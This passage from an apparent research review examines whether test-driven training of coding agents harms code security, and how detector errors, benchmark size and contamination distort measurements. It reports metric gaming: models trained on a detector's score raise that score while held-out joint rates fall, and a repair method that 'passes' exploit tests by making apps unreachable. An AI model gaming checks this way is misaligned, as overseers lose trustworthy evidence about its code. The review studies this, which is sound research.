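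An agent that tests its own code extensively can still miss a vulnerability. In one task, Kimi-K3 had to rebuild part of a Java application that imports uploaded archives containing YAML, a text format often used for settings. The agent wrote 33 checks of its own, found and fixed a problem with corrupt archives, and passed all 14 hidden functional tests. But it used the YAML library's default loader, which lets an uploaded file determine what kinds of Java object the program creates, and it failed all four security tests. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol used the library's restricted loader and passed.

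Some types of weakness were much harder for agents to avoid than others. Across all six agents, 34% of attempts at memory-safety tasks produced code that was both working and secure, compared with 0.7% for tasks in which a program might reveal information it should withhold. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* explains that a bounds check is part of writing careful code, whereas deciding who may see which data depends on a policy that the request never states. It suggests that training agents to pass tests could cause this pattern.

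The pattern fits the selection formula, but the same difference could exist before any reinforcement learning, because models first learn to imitate human code, which contains far more bounds checks than statements of who may read a particular record. Only results from the same models before reinforcement learning could distinguish between these explanations.

### What a trend across products can support

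On SusVibes, much of the improvement in the joint rate comes from agents finishing more tasks. This is evidence against the idea that learning to program better is enough to make code secure. There is also no sign of a general collapse like the one in REAL's SafeSQL experiment. Smaller effects in either direction remain possible, especially since many of the differences between agents are only a few tasks.

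A steady conditional rate can also hide large effects that cancel out. Suppose newer training data raises the rate from 25% to 35%, and reinforcement learning on tests then lowers it to 27%. A comparison of only the finished products would show a two-point rise, just as it would if the data and reinforcement learning had each added one point. Veracode's slow upward trend is ambiguous in the same way.

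A model's memory of public code can also affect its security score, and this has little to do with rewards. Security experts examined 120 failed attempts from *Last Secure Code Benchmark* and found that GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Fable 5 often reproduced a project's original code, including its vulnerability. A model that had memorised the repaired version could score well by reproducing that instead. Since SusVibes also uses public projects, a newer model's score may depend on which versions appeared in its pretraining data.

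Successive models from one company can have the same total score but do better in different languages. In the FALCON study's CWEval results for untreated models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 each wrote working, secure code for 83 of the 119 tasks, but Opus 4.8 solved five more tasks in C and Python than Opus 4.7 and five fewer in Go.

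## How far can the security measurements be trusted?

A measured vulnerability rate depends on both the model and the method used to detect vulnerabilities. When the rate changes after a round of training, detection errors could have made the change look smaller or larger than it was, or produced all of it.

### How often detectors are right

*Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*, the FALCON paper, compared several detectors on CWEval programs written by GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. CWEval's own tests determined which programs were vulnerable. All figures are percentages.

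| Detector | Vulnerable programs caught | Secure programs wrongly flagged | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL, a static analyser | 33.6 | 18.0 | 56.7 |
| GPT-5.2 reading the source code | 72.0 | 50.4 | 61.2 |
| GPT-5.2 reading a record of the program's run | 99.8 | 23.9 | 88.0 |
| FALCON, crash check only | 68.3 | 2.2 | 83.1 |
| FALCON, crash check and fixed rules | 97.4 | 2.3 | 97.5 |
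| FALCON, with GPT-5-mini for unclear cases | 99.8 | 2.7 | 98.7 |

These figures imply that about 52% of the cases were vulnerable, so calling every program vulnerable would have scored almost as well as CodeQL.

The comparison gives an advantage to the checks that run the code. FALCON's checks used attack inputs that CWEval's developers had already written, so they didn't have to find an attack, and their scores above 97% measure only how well they recognise a successful one. Some of CodeQL's apparent false alarms may also be real flaws that CWEval doesn't test for.

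Even so, *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) found almost the same catch rate for CodeQL by a different method. Reviewers hand-labelled 1,080 programs written by GPT-4o, looking only for the weakness each task was meant to elicit. CodeQL caught 34% of the vulnerable programs, and Semgrep, another static analyser, caught 54%.

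Semgrep and the reviewers classified similar shares of the programs as secure (60% and 61%), but only because Semgrep's two kinds of error nearly cancelled out. Its published accuracy implies that it missed about 190 vulnerable programs and wrongly flagged about 210 secure ones.

Different analysers can also give very different rates for the same code. Kadam cites a study in which Bandit flagged 28% to 46% of generated programs, while CodeQL flagged 9% to 17%.

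### How errors shrink a real change

Let v be the true vulnerability rate, t the share of vulnerable programs that a detector catches, and f the share of secure programs that it wrongly flags. Then

$$\text{reported rate} = t\,v + f\,(1-v)$$

In the FALCON paper, CodeQL flags 33.6% of vulnerable code and 18.0% of code that isn't vulnerable. At those rates, if training lowered the true vulnerability rate from 50% to 40%, the reported rate would fall by only about 1.6 points, from about 25.8% (0.336 × 0.50 + 0.180 × 0.50) to about 24.2% (0.336 × 0.40 + 0.180 × 0.60).

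A change that small is hard to distinguish from chance. Excluding zero from a 95% confidence interval around the ten-point difference would take about 190 independent programs per model with a perfect detector, but about 5,900 with CodeQL's error rates.

If the detector's error rates stay the same, the reported change equals the true change multiplied by t − f. Since t − f can't exceed 1, the reported change can't be larger than the true one. On SafeSQL, REAL's detector reported an 82-point rise in the 7B model's vulnerability rate. If the error rates were constant, the true rise was at least that large.

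The same reasoning weakens the most reassuring result from test-only training. The 7B model's conditional secure rate on SecCodePLT+ stayed at 36.7%, but a poor detector could show almost no change even if the true rate had moved by ten points. The increase in working but vulnerable programs is better supported because it comes mainly from the functional tests. The functional rate rose from 30% to 78%, so the true vulnerability rate among working programs would have had to fall by more than 60% to prevent that increase.

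### How a change in style can look like a change in security

Training can also change the error rates by changing how a model writes code. *ZeroFalse* (2025) explains that static analysers often treat every path through a program as one that can run, and flag any route by which untrusted data might reach a sensitive operation. Safe code that builds a database query in pieces could therefore trigger a false alarm.

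Suppose test-only training makes this style more common and raises the share of secure programs that CodeQL wrongly flags from 18% to 30%. If the true vulnerability rate stays at 50%, the reported rate rises from 25.8% to 31.8%. With the original error rates, the true rate would have to rise by about 38 percentage points to produce the same increase in the reported rate.

A change in style can also make a model look safer. If the model starts putting dangerous calls in helper functions that the analyser can't follow, the catch rate might fall from 34% to 20%. The reported vulnerability rate would then fall to 19%, although half the programs would still be vulnerable.

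*Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) compared alerts from Semgrep and Bandit with the results of exploits on working BaxBench applications. The analysers flagged 42% of the exploitable applications written by Qwen2.5-72B and 32% of those written by DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, but the samples are small enough that this difference could be chance.

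For DeepSeek, the published figures imply that the analysers flagged 36% of the applications that resisted the exploits and a slightly smaller share of those that didn't. An analyser with these error rates would report slightly more vulnerabilities if the model became safer. The most common alert warned against a network setting that BaxBench requires.

The differences between benchmarks were much larger. The analysers caught only 4% to 6% of the insecure working programs on SecEvalPlus, but 80% to 94% on RiskyPy, whose creators had selected tasks that triggered alerts. The analysers' error rates could therefore change when training lets a model solve new kinds of task, even if its coding style stays the same.

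SafeSQL tests only one kind of weakness, so a change in the mix of tasks is unlikely to explain the collapse in its scores. For a change in coding style to explain it, the false-alarm rate of REAL's detector would have had to rise from at most 13% to at least 93%, assuming that 10 of the 7B model's 85 programs were truly vulnerable both before and after training.

### Better scores without better security

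A detector's score becomes less trustworthy when a model is trained to raise it. In the FALCON paper's reinforcement learning runs, half of the reward was a security score. This score came from REAL's static analyser in some runs and from SecCodePRM, a model trained to judge code security, in others.

For the 3B model, the training reward kept rising under both scores, but the joint rate on 164 held-out tasks eventually fell. The joint rate comes from functional and security tests that were not used to compute the reward. The table gives the reported joint rates in percent.

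| Source of the security score | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| REAL's analyser | 38.8 | 57.1 |
| SecCodePRM | 29.5 | 54.5 |
| FALCON | 49.3 | 68.7 |

The falling joint rate could partly reflect overfitting, because the models trained on the same 655 tasks 50 times and were tested on different ones. But the paper also reports an experiment without training, in which GPT-5.4-mini repeatedly revised its CWEval programs using feedback from a language model that judged the source code. After five rounds, the share of programs that the judge rated secure had risen by 16.0 percentage points, but the joint rate in CWEval's tests hadn't changed.

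Feedback from CodeQL worked better despite its many errors. The share of programs that passed CodeQL's checks rose by 5.0 points, and the joint rate by 6.7 points. A weak detector can therefore help a model improve its code, even if the detector's score is a poor measure of the improvement.

The SafeSQL collapse isn't open to this objection, because test-only RL doesn't reward the detector's score.

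Kadam found a similar gap across 29 techniques for making code more secure, tested on Gemma 4 31B. The baseline generated several programs per task and selected one with the help of static analysers. Compared with this baseline, 23 of the techniques reduced insecure-code detections on CyberSecEval, but only 6 raised the joint rate on CWEval.

These counts compare single estimates, and a typical difference on CWEval is uncertain by about 6 points either way, so several techniques could appear better or worse than the baseline by chance. The two benchmarks also contain different tasks. But 23 against 6 is a large gap, and it suggests that fewer detections are weak evidence that more of the code is both working and secure.

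In the RiskyPy experiment, Lunghi and colleagues gave models the analysers' alerts to help them correct their code. The share of programs that worked and triggered no alerts rose significantly in all 12 comparisons. But when a language model judged the same programs, the share that were working and secure rose significantly in only two comparisons.

When the researchers inserted the alerts as comments in DeepSeek's code, the share of programs that worked and had no alerts rose from 10.0% to 22.4%, while the share that worked and that the judge considered secure fell from 52.5% to 45.7%. The judge is also imperfect. Two human experts agreed with each other on only 33 of 50 programs, and the judge agreed with them on about 85% of those.

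### Broken programs and longer programs

Broken code can look secure even when researchers test it by running exploits. In Lunghi and colleagues' BaxBench experiment, exploits initially succeeded against 26.2% of Qwen2.5-Coder-14B's applications. After an automated repair method revised the code, no exploits succeeded, but none of the applications worked either. The repairs had changed the network address each application listened on, so neither users nor attackers could reach it.

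An evaluation's token limit can cause programs to fail. CWEval originally limited each answer to 2,048 tokens, which a reasoning model can use up before it finishes writing the program. Santos de Moura and colleagues raised the limit to 65,536 tokens for most of their models. Under the old limit, training that makes a model reason for longer could appear to make its code worse.

Fewer broken programs could account for about half of the small fall in the secure rate of REAL's 7B model on SecCodePLT+. They can't explain the SafeSQL collapse, because the joint rate, which never counts broken programs, fell there too.

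Longer programs give an analyser more code to flag. Suppose each line of secure code has a 0.4% chance of triggering a false alarm, independently of the others. A 50-line program then has an 18% chance of at least one false alarm, and a 100-line program has a 33% chance. Doubling the length would make the model look less secure even if its code contained no more vulnerabilities. Counting findings per thousand lines creates the opposite problem, because harmless extra lines lower the rate.

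Kadam cites a study in which agents' code was 2.3 times as verbose as code in open-source Python projects, but found no direct measurement of whether longer reasoning leads to longer code, so it is unclear how much code length affects comparisons between reasoning models and others. Length alone is very unlikely to explain the SafeSQL result, in which the flagged share of the 7B model's programs rose from 12% to 94%. If each line were equally likely to trigger an alert, the programs would have had to become more than 20 times as long to produce that rise.

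### What 119 tasks can show

Small benchmarks add random error even if every verdict is correct. Suppose a model writes one program for each of CWEval's 119 tasks and 71 of them are both working and secure, a joint rate of 59.7%. The usual 95% confidence interval is

$$0.597 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.597 \times 0.403}{119}} = 0.597 \pm 0.088$$

or about 51% to 68%. A second model could score several points higher without being any better on similar tasks.

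Comparing two models on the same tasks gives a narrower interval, because only the tasks where their results differ matter. If the trained model writes working, secure code on 15 tasks where the original model failed, but fails on 8 where the original succeeded, the joint rate rises by 5.9 points. The uncertainty is about 7.8 points in either direction, so the true effect could be zero or slightly negative. Kadam reports uncertainties of 5.4 to 8.5 points for such comparisons on CWEval.

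Generating more programs per task reduces random variation from individual answers, but the result still depends on which 119 tasks the benchmark contains. Santos de Moura and colleagues generated 100 programs per task and compared the newest flagship model in each family with the earliest one they tested. Their published p-values still imply uncertainties of roughly 3 to 8 points in the change in working but vulnerable code.

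The 7B model's joint rate on SafeSQL fell by 55 points, with an uncertainty of at most about 12 points, so the choice of test tasks can't explain the fall. But that uncertainty doesn't include variation between training runs, and REAL reports only one run per setting. Most of the differences between released reasoning models and coding agents are much smaller than the SafeSQL fall, so they don't rule out a modest effect of test-only training in either direction.

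### Familiar tasks and security hints

CWEval appeared in January 2025 with a secure solution to every task, so newer models may remember some of those solutions from training.

The age of a benchmark can reverse the apparent effect of a technique. Kadam found that 58 of 66 techniques lowered the functional rate on an older set of public problems, while 44 raised it on problems published after the model's training data ended. The model may have memorised the older problems, or its scores on them may have been so near the maximum that they had more room to fall than to rise.

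Contamination is a serious problem when comparing product generations, since their training data differ. It matters less for a matched pair such as REAL's, because both models learned from the same data before test-only training began.

Prompts can also affect the result. A single sentence in the prompt almost doubled GPT-5.6-Sol's conditional secure rate on *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, so if only one of two models receives a security reminder, the difference in prompts could easily outweigh any effect of training. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) reports that BaxBench's more specific security reminder was written to match its tests.

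A reminder to write secure code can also hide harm from training when the models before and after training both receive it. Suppose training that rewards only passing tests makes a model stop using parameterised queries by default, but it still uses them when asked for secure code. With the reminder, the model would look equally secure before and after training. The difference would appear only with prompts that don't mention security.
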